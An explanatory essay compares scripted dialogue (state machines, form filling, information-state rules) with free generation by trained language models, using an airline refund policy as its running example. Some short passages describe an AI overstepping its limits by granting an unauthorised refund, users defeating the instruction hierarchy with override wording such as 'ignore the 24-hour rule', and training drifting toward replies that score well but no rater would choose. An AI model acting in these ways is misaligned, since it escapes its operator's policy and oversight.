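# Scripted Dialogue and Free Generation as Ways to Control What a Conversational System Does

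## Two ways to decide what a machine says next

A conversational system is a program that people use by talking or typing to it in ordinary language. Examples include an airline's chat window, a bank's automated phone line, the voice assistant on a phone and a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. After each message the program has to reply, and sometimes it also has to act, for example by looking up or cancelling a booking. An organisation can control what the program does in two ways. Its programmers can write the conversation in advance as a script, which fixes the order of moves and the wording of the replies. Or they can let a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, compose each reply, which is called free generation. Hybrid systems lie in between, with a model handling the language and ordinary code making some or all of the decisions.

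### A flight to cancel

The difference is clear when a customer asks an airline to cancel a flight and refund the fare. The airline's policy is a set of three rules for its system to follow. The system must check the customer's identity before doing anything else. A refund is due only if the booking is less than 24 hours old or the airline cancelled the flight. The system must not change anything until the customer has confirmed the change.

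The identity check and the confirmation are rules about the order of steps, so a system can break them even when the final booking is correct. The refund rule depends only on the time of the booking and the status of the flight. A customer who booked three days ago on a flight that is still running gets no refund, whatever their reason for not travelling.

Researchers have tested language models on airline bookings since *τ-bench* (2024), whose airline rules are much more complicated than these and vary with membership tier and cabin class. The policy text in its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), requires the model to list the details of any change, get an explicit yes before making it, and refuse requests that break the rules. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes the airline task, with 50 scored cases. To pass a case, the system must leave the reservations database in exactly the right state and tell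 the customer every required fact. A second model also judges whether the system followed the policy, but this does not affect the score, so a system could cancel the right booking without asking for confirmation and still pass.

### One turn of a classical system

Suppose the customer writes, "I need to cancel my Friday flight to Denver and get my money back." A classical system deals with this message in four steps, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, describe a component for each. (A phone system also needs speech recognition at the front and speech synthesis at the back.)

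The system first turns the sentence into a small structured record. It assigns the message an intent from a fixed list of user goals, which here might be CANCEL-BOOKING. It also fills slots, the named pieces of information that the task requires, here a destination and a date. In the simplest systems, a programmer writes patterns to do this. The textbook's pattern for setting an alarm matches phrases such as "wake me up" and "set an alarm", but misses requests worded in ways the pattern doesn't cover. Most systems instead use a trained classifier, which labels each word as the beginning of a slot value, the inside of one, or neither, and assigns an intent to the whole sentence. A dictionary can then convert the values to a standard form, so that "SF" and "San Francisco" both become SFO.

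The system then updates the dialogue state, its record of the whole conversation so far. After the customer's latest message, the state might hold the intent, the destination, the date, an empty slot for the booking number, and two entries showing that the customer has not proved their identity or confirmed anything.

The dialogue manager, the component that keeps this record, now chooses a move. Early commercial systems asked questions until all the slots were full, then queried the database and reported the answer. Jurafsky and Martin call the rule for choosing moves the dialogue policy. In the airline case, the identity entry is still blank, so the system asks for the booking number. The choice can also depend on how confident the speech recogniser was. One scheme uses three thresholds. The system rejects anything below the lowest and asks "Is that correct?" about anything between the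 lowest and the middle. Between the middle and the top, it works the value into its next question, as in "When do you want to travel to Shanghai?" Above the top threshold, it moves on without checking.

Last, the system produces a sentence, usually by taking a template written beforehand and filling its gaps from the state. One template might be "Please give me the booking number for your flight to CITY," where CITY is the gap. Apart from what goes into the gaps, every word the customer could see is written before the conversation starts.

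### One turn of a language model

A language model has no slots and no list of moves, and the text of the conversation serves as its record. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) defines what the model computes as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The surrounding program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This process, called sampling, continues until the reply is complete.

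If the reply so far is "Could you give me your", the model might assign a probability of 0.6 to "booking" and 0.3 to "reservation", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Either of the likely words would work. But the same kind of sampling also determines whether a reply opens with a question about identity or with "Sure, I've cancelled that". No separate component chooses the move before the wording begins, so the sampled words determine the move. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, which can serve as a kind of plan, but that reasoning is sampled in the same way.

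A person can converse with such a model once it has a wrapper program that alternates the user's text with the model's and an opening prompt that sets up the conversation. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* warns that a system with only these additions is liable to produce toxic or unsafe text, which is one reason developers further train their models in how to behave.

In a commercial product, much of the scene-setting is in the system prompt, the text instructions the operator supplies before the user speaks. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) prints one for the airline task. This prompt casts the model as a professional customer service agent who must resolve the customer's issue in line with company policy, and it lists fourteen functions for handling bookings, including get_reservation_details, cancel_reservation and transfer_to_human_agents.

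Those functions are tools, and the model requests one with a tool call, which gives the function's name and inputs as text in an agreed format. The wrapper runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. With the Denver customer, the model would probably ask for identification, call get_reservation_details once it had a booking number, and find the time of the booking in the result. It should then explain whether a refund is due, ask the customer to confirm, and call cancel_reservation only if they say yes.

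The classical system enforces the 24-hour rule with a line of code that compares two times, while the language model's version states the rule in a sentence in the prompt. Unless somebody adds code to check it, whether the second system follows the rule depends on how reliably the model's training leads it to follow such instructions.

### Who chooses the move and who writes the words

The contrast between scripts and language models combines two separate questions: what determines the next move, and what produces the words. Textbooks have long treated these separately, as "content planning" and "sentence realization", and real systems have used all four combinations of script and model.

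In GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program, code chose each move and templates supplied the sentences, while in ChatGPT a model does both. Two other systems mix these approaches. One is a customer service agent that Amazon began testing on its website in 2020, and the other is Genie, a research system from *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (2024).

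| | People write the words | A model writes the words |
|---|---|---|
| **Code chooses the move** | GUS (1977) | Genie (2024) |
| **A model chooses the move** | Amazon's template ranker (2020) | ChatGPT (2022) |

In Genie, the developer fills in a worksheet that specifies what the task requires. Code uses the worksheet to decide what the system should do next, then passes the result to a language model as a list of acts. In one example from course enrolment, the acts are REPORT and ASK, and the model turns them into a sentence giving the maximum number of units for a course and a question about whether the student would like to take it. An airline could have code decide that no refund is due and have the model tell the customer. The prompt instructs the model to use only the acts it is given, but the model might not follow that instruction, so the code controls what happens to the booking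 more tightly than what the customer hears about it.

Amazon's agent, by contrast, uses a neural network instead of a flow chart to choose replies from a fixed set. *Goal-Oriented End-to-End Conversational Models* (Lu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) describes the research behind it. The researchers drew up about 100 reply templates from old chats, half for cancelling orders and half for questions about refunds on returned goods. The network converts the conversation and one candidate reply into two lists of numbers, then combines them into a score between 0 and 1 for how well the reply fits. The highest-scoring templates become the suggestions. The network learned from about five million pairs of conversations and replies. Some pairs matched a conversation with the reply a human agent had actually sent, and others matched the same replies with conversations picked at random.

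Lu and colleagues also trained a model that wrote its replies from scratch, and compared it with the ranker in 613 live customer contacts. Human agents saw four suggestions at each turn and could send one, edit it or type their own reply. For order cancellations, they accepted one of the generated replies on 75% of turns and one of the ranked templates on 63%. When both models also received details of the customer's account, such as whether the order could still be cancelled, the figures were 80% and 76%. Counting only the top suggestion, the ranker was level or slightly ahead. Each version handled only about a hundred contacts, so the small gaps mean little. The account details raised the ranker's acceptance rate by 13 points, which was more than the generative model's lead over the ranker in any of the comparisons.

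Amazon chose the ranker for its public website because it let the company control the agent's vocabulary. It kept the free-writing model for internal tests. Poddar, Szarvas and colleagues (2022), also at Amazon, later developed a way to build the template set semi-automatically from past conversations and to rank many more candidates.

### From ELIZA to language models

The history starts with a program that had no task. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes software at MIT that scanned each typed sentence for keywords, took the highest-ranking one and applied a rule that split the sentence and reassembled some of the pieces. "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you". If the program found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum kept the rules in a separate file, called the script, so a German or Welsh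 version needed no change to the program. He gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without anyone assuming that the therapist knows nothing about boats.

GUS did have a task, planning simple trips by air. It worked from a frame, a kind of form with a slot for each thing it needed to know and a question for each slot. A client could fill several slots in one sentence, and GUS would then skip the questions already answered. *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021) reprints a conversation in which GUS asks what time the client wants to leave and the client replies with the time they have to arrive. GUS still offers a flight, one that lands at 9.15.

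Many of the phone systems that companies later installed were more rigid than this. McTear's 2002 survey, *Spoken Dialogue Technology*, found that most commercial spoken systems were state machines, which take the caller through a finite set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. This design makes speech recognition easier, because the recogniser needs only a small vocabulary when the only question is the day of travel. *Conversational Interfaces* (Zue and Glass, 2000) compared such systems to touch-tone menus and gave "Please say just the departure city" as a typical prompt. It also described problems with the other extreme, where a caller may say anything ("I want to visit my grandmother") and easily strays beyond what the system can handle.

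In a recorded call transcribed by the Linguistic Data Consortium, a caller asks a demonstration system at SRI, a research institute in California, for a trip to Atlanta from the airport in Baltimore. The system misrecognises part of this as "Portland", reads back an itinerary to Portland and asks if it is right. The caller says, "That is correct yes". The system apologises and asks for a yes or a no. The caller says yes, and the system then asks about a return flight from Portland. The confirmation step ran as its designers wrote it but didn't correct the destination.

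Trained models then replaced the parts of the pipeline one by one. Researchers applied machine learning to slot filling in the 1990s, and around 2000 groups at AT&T and Bell Laboratories began using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to choose the system's actions. Products changed more slowly. Siri brought the GUS design to a mass market around 2010, and Alexa and Google Assistant followed. In these products, a classifier typically identified the user's intent, while handwritten rules and templates handled much of the rest. As late as 2020, Amazon described most text-based customer service agents as something like flow charts.

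OpenAI released ChatGPT, a system with no frame and no templates, to the public in November 2022. A year later, Amazon announced Q, a generative AI chatbot for businesses (Associated Press, *Amazon launches its answer to ChatGPT*, 2023). Less than four years earlier, Amazon had let its customers see only sentences from an approved list.

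## The case for writing the conversation in advance

Much of the argument for scripts comes from engineers who built phone systems for companies. In *Where do we go from here?*, Pieraccini and Huerta (2005) compared commercial systems with those being built in research laboratories. Researchers hoped to let callers speak as freely as they would to another person. Companies wanted callers to finish what they had phoned to do, and Pieraccini and Huerta argued that letting them speak freely often got in the way of that.

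Their main requirement is that designers completely specify the system's behaviour for every situation or class of situations that may arise. "No unpredictable user input should ever lead to unforeseeable behaviour," they write. They accept only two outcomes. Either the caller completes the task as designed, or the system starts a fallback that the designers planned, such as passing the call to a human operator. They call this requirement VUI-completeness, after "voice user interface", but it makes sense for a chat window too.

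A complete specification is a document that a client can read. It contains a graph of all the states the conversation can be in, and tables giving the exact wording of each prompt, the kinds of answer the system accepts and the conditions for moving on. The client signs it off, and developers build what it describes. An airline's lawyers could review every sentence the system might say about refunds, because there would be only a few. If the airline later suspected that the developers had built the wrong thing, it could compare the system with the document. Pieraccini and Huerta point out that the travel-planning systems in Communicator, a US defence department research programme, had no such specification. With one, part of the evaluation would have been a check that each system complied.

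### The airline script as a state machine

The graph in such a document is a drawing of a state machine, which has a precise definition. It consists of:

- S, a finite set of states
- Σ, a finite set of inputs
- Λ, a finite set of outputs
- s₀, the member of S where every conversation starts
- δ: S × Σ → S, the transition function, which gives the next state for each pair of state and input
- λ: S → Λ, the output function, which gives what the system says or does in each state.

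The system begins in s₀ and produces the output λ(s₀). When an input x arrives, it moves to the state δ(s₀, x), produces the output for that state, and waits again. (In another common version, the output depends on the input as well as the state.)

A machine with nine states and eight inputs can follow the airline's three rules on identity, refunds and confirmation. Some inputs come from the customer, such as *yes*, and others from the airline's computers, such as *match*, which means the customer's details agree with the booking. The eighth input, *other*, covers everything else, including silence and database errors.

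| State | What the system does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| START | Asks how it can help | *cancel* → IDENTIFY |
| IDENTIFY | Asks for the booking number and a security code, and looks them up | *match* → CHECK |
| CHECK | Compares the booking time and flight status with the refund rule | *due* → OFFER REFUND; *not due* → OFFER CANCELLATION |
| OFFER REFUND | "I can cancel your flight to CITY and refund AMOUNT. Shall I go ahead?" | *yes* → REFUND; *no* → END |
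| OFFER CANCELLATION | "I can cancel your flight to CITY, but the fare is not refundable. Shall I go ahead?" | *yes* → CANCEL; *no* → END |
| REFUND | Cancels the booking, refunds the fare and tells the customer | *done* → END |
| CANCEL | Cancels the booking without a refund and tells the customer | *done* → END |
| END | Says goodbye | stays in END |
| AGENT | Transfers the customer to a person | stays in AGENT |

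In the first seven states, any input missing from the table leads to AGENT. The customer who booked a Denver flight three days ago would go from START to IDENTIFY, CHECK and then OFFER CANCELLATION. If they answered that their mother was ill, the input would be *other* and the system would transfer them to a person.

Completeness corresponds to δ being total, which means it has a value for every pair of state and input. Nine states and eight inputs make 72 pairs. Ten are the moves listed in the table, 46 lead to AGENT, and 16 keep a finished conversation in END or AGENT. The designer has considered only the ten listed moves individually, but δ is defined for all 72 pairs.

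The current state is the machine's only memory. It has no counter for failed attempts, so the designer would have to add another state, IDENTIFY AGAIN, to give customers a second try at the booking number.

### Checking every path

A program can check this graph against the airline's policy. For the identity rule, it deletes the *match* arrow from IDENTIFY to CHECK and works out which states a conversation could still reach. It starts with a list containing only START, adds every state one arrow away from anything on the list, and repeats until there are no new states to add. The final list is START, IDENTIFY and AGENT. Neither REFUND nor CANCEL is on it, so every path to either one includes a successful identity check.

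The same method works for the other rules. Without the *yes* arrow out of OFFER REFUND, a conversation can reach every state except REFUND, so the system cannot give a refund without a confirmation. Without the *due* arrow out of CHECK, a conversation again cannot reach REFUND. The search checks each arrow at most once, so it is quick even for a very large script, and it covers conversations of any length.

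If a designer added a shortcut for frequent flyers from START straight to OFFER REFUND, the check would find a path to REFUND that avoids *match* and could print it. The designer could then remove the shortcut before any customer used it. According to Pieraccini and Huerta, the software that runs commercial scripts can run related checks, such as looking for loops and for states that no conversation can reach.

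These checks cover only the graph. They can't verify that the code behind CHECK compares the times correctly, that the security code went to the right phone, or that a customer meant yes when the system counted their message as *yes*.

### Forms, statecharts and information states

A plain state machine is poorly suited to people who volunteer information, because it needs separate arrows for every combination of details they might give at once. Form filling solves this by storing the answers outside the graph, as GUS did with its frame. VoiceXML, a standard language for writing phone applications, fills forms using a procedure called the Form Interpretation Algorithm. After each answer, the program returns to the top of its list of slots and asks about the first empty one. In an example from Pieraccini and Huerta, a caller answers "Which flight?" with a destination and an airline, so the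 program asks only for the origin and the date.

With this extra memory, the system is no longer strictly a finite-state machine, since its position in the graph alone doesn't determine what happens next. The path check also gets harder, because the search has to treat each combination of position and memory entries as a separate state. Each yes-or-no entry, such as whether the user has passed an identity check, doubles the number of states.

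Statecharts, which David Harel introduced in 1987, keep the graph but make it more compact. A state can contain other states, and an arrow from the outer state applies to everything inside it. The airline could put its first seven states inside one called IN PROGRESS, and a single arrow from there to AGENT would replace all 46 fallback moves. States can also run in parallel and broadcast events to one another. *Combining Information State Update, Harel Statecharts and LLMs* (Maraev, Berman and Larsson, 2025) illustrates this with a "parrot" program that repeats whatever it hears. One part listens, another manages the dialogue and a third speaks, all at the same time. When the listening part recognises words, it broadcasts them. The dialogue part stores them as the latest move and then broadcasts its own event, and the speaking part reads the words aloud.

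In *Information state and dialogue management in the TRINDI Dialogue Move Engine Toolkit* (2000), Larsson and Traum replaced the position in a graph with a structured record. In their example, the private part of the record holds what the system takes to be true and an agenda of things to do. The shared part holds the facts both sides have accepted, the questions under discussion and the latest move. Update rules with conditions and effects change the record.

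If the first item on the agenda is to find out where the user wants to go, a rule selects the matching question and the system asks it. Because the latest move was a question and raising that question is at the top of the agenda, a second rule removes the item from the agenda and adds the question to those under discussion. When the user answers "Malvern", a third rule checks that this answers the top question, removes the question and adds the destination to the shared facts. The program keeps applying the first rule whose conditions hold until none do.

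A state machine is a special case of this design, in which the record contains only the number of the current state and every rule is a transition. Converting this design into a state machine can be difficult, as Larsson and Traum note, because the number of possible records need not be finite. But a designer can still check some policies by inspecting the rules. In the airline's version, the rule that issues a refund would have three conditions: the customer has proved their identity, the refund is due, and the customer has said yes. A program could confirm that every rule that issues a refund includes the identity condition, and that only a successful lookup can mark the identity as proved. The conversation could then proceed in any order without weakening the identity requirement.

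Writing these rules and plans by hand takes time, and some of their supporters now use language models to help. Maraev and colleagues give a model definitions and sample dialogues, and it drafts the plans for a particular task and the code that connects them to a database. General dialogue rules written by people then determine the system's moves in live conversations. The researchers have not yet evaluated this framework empirically.

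### Directed questions and open ones

Experimental results once supported scripts as well. Many phone systems used directed dialogue, in which the system asks narrow questions such as "From which city is the flight departing?" instead of "How can I help you?" Pieraccini and Huerta claimed that, with the technology of the time, this could produce much higher task completion rates than free speech. Narrow questions make speech easier to recognise, and people stumble less when they know what to say.

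In *Preference, perception, and task completion of open, menu-based, and directed prompts*, Williams, Shaw and colleagues (2003) compared several designs for routing calls in the retail industry. A directed design scored highest on both task completion and preference, and the open design had the lowest completion. But people liked another directed design least, so narrow questions did not guarantee a good system.

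Part of the advantage comes from better speech recognition. *What Can I Say?* (Walker, Fromer and colleagues, 1998) compared two versions of a program for checking email by phone. One told users what they could say at each step, and the other let them put a whole command in their own words. Across three tasks and 36 users, average recognition scores were between 0.87 and 0.92 for the guided version and between 0.68 and 0.76 for the freer one. Users' success rates did not differ significantly. By the third task the freer version was also quicker, taking 233 seconds on average against 318, but users preferred the guided one. Their satisfaction depended more on how well the program recognised their speech than on how long the task took.

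Callers also have trouble with open questions when recognition isn't a problem. In *Two Studies of Open vs. Directed Dialog Strategies in Spoken Dialog Systems*, Witt and Williams (2003) had people, not software, judge whether a caller's first reply contained enough information to route the call. On a consumer electronics support line, 47%, 54% and 67% of callers gave a usable reply to three directed openings. For the matching open versions, the figures were 31%, 36% and 46%, although only about 50 callers heard each one. Between 18% and 36% of callers who heard an open version were obviously confused, saying things like "Hello?", compared with 2% to 4% for the directed versions.

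The difference almost disappeared on a telecommunications company's human resources line, where the directed opening worked for 71% of callers and the open ones for 67% to 73%. These callers were employees, who already had some idea what the line was for. Other experiments didn't favour directed dialogue. *Effects of dialog initiative and multi-modal presentation strategies* found no significant effect on satisfaction or perceived task completion in a staff directory, and Chu-Carroll and Nickerson found that letting both the system and the user lead improved satisfaction and efficiency.

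Speech recognition had improved greatly by 2018, when *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) described its error rates as rivalling those of human transcribers, although the paper's own pilot still found very high error rates for non-native speakers. Customers who type don't need speech recognition. The old experiments are therefore weak evidence that a script would complete more tasks today. They are better evidence that people need to know what a system can do, but a system that asks an open question can also show them by giving examples.

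### Fixed wording and restricted input in health care

In medicine, the argument for scripts depends more on the harm a bad answer can do. Bickmore and colleagues asked 54 people to put medical problems to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant in their own words and then say what they would do. The participants settled on an action in 168 of 394 tasks. An internist and a pharmacist judged that 49 of these actions could have caused harm, including 27 that could have caused death. One participant told Siri about taking OxyContin for chronic back pain and asked how many drinks would be all right that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. with "chronic back pain" in its name, and the participant concluded that it was safe to drink until then.

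These assistants came before today's language models, and the researchers knew the tasks were beyond the assistants' abilities, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the causes are more useful. In the 44 harmful cases the researchers analysed in detail, the most common pattern was that the user left out something important and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. A scripted system with a slot for current medicines would ask about them even if the patient didn't think to mention them.

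*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) concluded that systems built mainly to give the public medical advice should not let people speak or type freely at all. A person could say billions of things, and the right response also depends on the context, so any test covers a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The paper recommended giving patients a set of replies to choose from, so that developers can validate every scenario and patients can see what the system can handle.

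Their experiment also raises doubts about a common safeguard, repeating a request back to the user. An accurate paraphrase shows only that the system has the right question, not that its answer is sound. They had 32 people put medical questions to simulated assistants, all of which gave harmful advice. Participants were more likely to say they would follow the advice if the assistant had first repeated their question correctly than if it had garbled it.

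Fixed wording lets a clinician approve each sentence in advance, and restricted input makes sure that the sentence appears only in the situation the clinician had in mind. Users of Woebot, a counselling program for depression, mostly chose from set replies, but at one point it asked them to type their negative thoughts. Bickmore and colleagues reported in 2018 that a user could enter a plan to commit suicide and receive the reply, "All of these thoughts are great to work on." A clinician could reasonably have approved that sentence for the thoughts Woebot's designers expected.

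*HealthDial* (Nouraei, Yong and Bickmore, 2025) describes a tool from the same research group that keeps both restrictions and uses a language model only for drafting. The model turns a patient leaflet into a state machine, which a health educator then edits. Patients hear only the edited version and reply by pressing buttons. In a test of the tool, nine people with counselling experience each had up to 30 minutes to build a conversation about screening for hereditary cancer. They typically made about four changes to the model's suggestions. Nouraei and colleagues take this as a sign that people accepted the suggestions. It may also mean that some of them didn't read the draft closely, which matters because the script's safety depends on their review.

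### Can a designer list the situations?

The case for writing a conversation in advance assumes that designers can predict what may happen in it. Some HealthDial participants found this hard. One planned the patient's questions while writing, then tried the finished conversation as a patient and "realized something is missing". Another pointed out that patients with something else on their minds would still have to pick one of the options. In *Challenges for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (1999), Glass reported a similar problem with Jupiter, an MIT phone line that gave short-term weather forecasts. Callers asked it for the average January rainfall in Guatemala and the time of high tide.

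Defenders of scripts can reply that a designer has to list only classes of input. Pieraccini and Huerta give the example of a technical support line. Callers often don't know whether their problem is with hardware, software or networking, so a menu doesn't help them. The system asks an open question, and a statistical classifier assigns the answer to one of a fixed set of categories. In state-machine notation, the classifier is a function c from all possible messages to the finite set Σ, which includes *other* for messages that fit no other category. The next state is then δ(s, c(u)) for any message u, including one that nobody anticipated.

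This fallback makes the script complete, but a system that immediately transferred every customer to a person would also be complete. A script's usefulness depends on how many conversations end in the fallback and whether someone is available to take them.

The reply also works only if one response suits every message in a class. A customer might write, "Cancel my flight home from Denver but keep the one going out." A classifier could reasonably label this *cancel*, and the airline's script would then offer to cancel the flight to Denver. The customer might notice the mistake at the confirmation question, or might say yes anyway, like the caller who agreed to an itinerary to Portland. The airline has approved what happens after each label, but it can't review in advance every message that will receive that label.

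Buttons avoid this problem by leaving the classification to the customer, who may not know which button to press. Pieraccini and Huerta therefore recommended directed dialogue for tasks that most callers already understand, such as ordering a pizza or checking whether a flight is on time. They thought the most complex problem-solving tasks might need a dialogue manager that works out its next step from a description of the goal. But they doubted designers could predict everything such a system would do, and still wanted it to meet the completeness requirement before a company sold it.

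## The case for a trained model that composes its own replies

Pieraccini and Huerta wanted designers to settle in advance what a system does with every class of input. Two of the largest developers of language models, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT), instead expect users to keep running into situations nobody wrote a rule for. Each company has published a long description of how its models should behave and trains them towards it. Both want the models to use judgement where instructions run out, but they also keep a few limits that no operator or user can lift.

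### Rules and judgement in two published texts

Anthropic calls its description a constitution. When it announced a new version in January 2026, it argued that to act well in new situations, a model has to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules." Much of the document therefore explains the reasons behind its guidance. Anthropic compares Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom an employer trusts to use judgement instead of a rigid checklist, and hopes that Claude will understand and agree with the reasoning behind its limits.

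Anthropic's other reason is that training a model to follow one narrow rule can change its behaviour in situations the rule doesn't cover. For example, if developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional subject, even when that isn't in the person's interest, the model may learn a broader habit of protecting itself rather than meeting the user's needs.

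A model that composes its own replies can still have some fixed rules. Anthropic grants that bright lines can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", which is roughly what Pieraccini and Huerta wanted from a specification. It uses them for its hard constraints, a short list of things Claude should never do. One of these, Fortune (2026) reported, is giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. A risk that severe justifies a rule that is sometimes too strict, because an error of judgement could do more harm.

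OpenAI describes how its models should behave in the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's stated aim in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* is for models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. An airline would be a developer in this scheme.

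Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the reorganised Spec with the earlier version and found that the order of authority was essentially the same and the "red-line principles" were unchanged. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) presents those principles as commitments on human safety and human rights, and they rule out using the company's models to create biological or nuclear weapons. Below them, the Spec ranks its instructions by how easily they can be overridden. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root-level instruction. A user can explicitly override a user-level principle, and a guideline gives way whenever the context suggests it should.

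Mowshowitz sees the Spec as principles and rules of action and the constitution as an attempt to shape character, and thinks the October revision made the two more different. OpenAI is also more explicit about how judgement can go wrong. A model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. In OpenAI's example, a user is about to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user may regret it, but shouldn't treat its guess about tomorrow's regret as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to instructions from developers and from itself, so using judgement in the Spec very often means noticing a problem and raising it.

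These documents describe aims, and how closely a model follows either one depends on its training. OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) pointed out.

### How training limits what a model writes

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a vast collection of it. At that stage it will continue a conversation in almost any style, including that of a rude or dishonest agent. Developers then adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ answers the conversation so far, x, with the whole reply y. It is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, each given everything before it. All the methods below work by raising some of these probabilities and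 lowering others.

**Imitation.** People, or another model, write good replies to many sample conversations. Training then changes θ to make those replies more likely, by minimising

L(θ) = − Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

where yₜ is the token at position t in the good reply and y₍<ₜ₎ is everything in the reply before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so the largest corrections come where the model found the good reply most surprising. Imitation has an obvious gap. It contains good replies only, with nothing to mark how bad the alternatives were.

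OpenAI used preference optimisation in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters rank several replies to the same conversation. Developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to any reply y in a conversation x. They fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring reply a to reply b is σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If one reply scores two points higher than another, raters should prefer it about 88% of the time.

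The language model then practises. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training changes θ to maximise

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- E is an average over sample conversations x and, in the first term, over replies y that the model itself writes.
- π_ref is the starting model, usually the one that imitation produced. It stays frozen.
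- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's. For one conversation it equals Σ_y π_θ(y | x) log[ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], which is zero when the two agree exactly.
- β is a positive number, chosen by the developers, that sets the price of drifting.

The penalty is there because the reward model only estimates what raters like. Without the penalty, training tends to produce strange replies that score well but that no rater would have chosen.

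This objective has an exact solution, which real training only approximates:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here π* is the best possible model under the objective, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward.

Suppose for simplicity that the model has only two possible replies to the customer who wants to cancel the Denver flight. One asks for the booking number and has a starting probability of 0.7. The other, which is forbidden, cancels the flight at once and starts at 0.3. The reward model scores them +1 and −1, respectively. With β at 0.5, the probability of the forbidden reply falls from 30% to about 0.8%. With β at 0.25, it falls to about 0.014%. It never reaches zero, because the multiplying factor is always positive. Wrong scores have an equally strong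 effect in the wrong direction. If raters had preferred the instant cancellation because it looked helpful, and the scores were reversed, its probability would have risen to 96% with β at 0.5.

Ranking replies by hand is slow, and a ranking doesn't record why one reply was better. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts a reply, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. The model is then trained to imitate the rewritten replies. A model also judges which of two replies better fits a principle, and these judgments replace many of the human rankings used to train the reward model. The principles affect the finished system only through these examples and the reward model's scores, so the system can't consult their text during a conversation unless someone also puts it in the prompt.

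**Ranking the operator above the user.** The model receives the system prompt, the customer's messages and the results of tool calls as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each part came from. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described a way to train a model to treat those parts differently, which they called the "instruction hierarchy". They generated conversations in which a lower-ranking instruction either fits with a higher-ranking one or conflicts with it. The model is trained to follow both if they fit and, if they conflict, to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. For an airline, a customer's request to continue in Spanish fits with the system prompt, while "ignore the 24-hour rule" conflicts with it. The ranking is a learned tendency that no outside code enforces, and users can sometimes find wording that defeats it.

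### The airline's policy in a prompt

With a model trained this way, the airline no longer needs the nine-state table. Its system prompt could state the three rules on identity, refunds and confirmation in a few sentences, then list the tools.

A trained model can handle the two messages that the script handled poorly. When the customer answered the confirmation question by mentioning a sick mother, the script transferred the customer to a human agent. A model can say it is sorry, explain that the fare is still not refundable, and ask whether to cancel anyway. It can also respond to the whole request in "Cancel my flight home from Denver but keep the one going out," without having to fit it into a category called *cancel*.

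Cases the policy doesn't cover are harder. Suppose the airline moved the Friday flight from the morning to late at night, so the customer will miss the wedding they were travelling to. They booked three days ago and the flight is still running, so the script's answer is *not due*. But the airline presumably refunds cancelled flights because customers shouldn't pay for a journey it failed to provide, and a similar reason could apply here. A model that had learned to look for a rule's purpose might notice this, tell the customer that the written policy doesn't allow a refund, and hand the case to somebody with the authority to make an exception. If it issued the refund itself, it would be doing what OpenAI warns against.

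The airline gives up the path check, because a prompt has no arrows for a program to delete. A model computes the probability of each token with a formula that always gives a number above zero, so every reply, including a premature call to cancel_reservation, has some chance of following any conversation. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which removes some of these replies, but the cut-off depends on how likely a token is, not on the airline's policy. If the model writes the call in the right format, the wrapper runs it without checking whether the customer has proved who they are.

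Each of the three rules therefore holds with some probability:

P(all three hold) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where p₁ is the chance that the model checks identity first, p₂ the chance that it then applies the refund rule correctly, and p₃ the chance that, having done both, it waits for a real yes. If each were 0.99, the product would be about 0.97, and roughly 300 of every 10,000 cancellations would break a rule somewhere. At 0.9999 each, the figure would be three. These are invented numbers, and measured ones vary a great deal between models and tasks.

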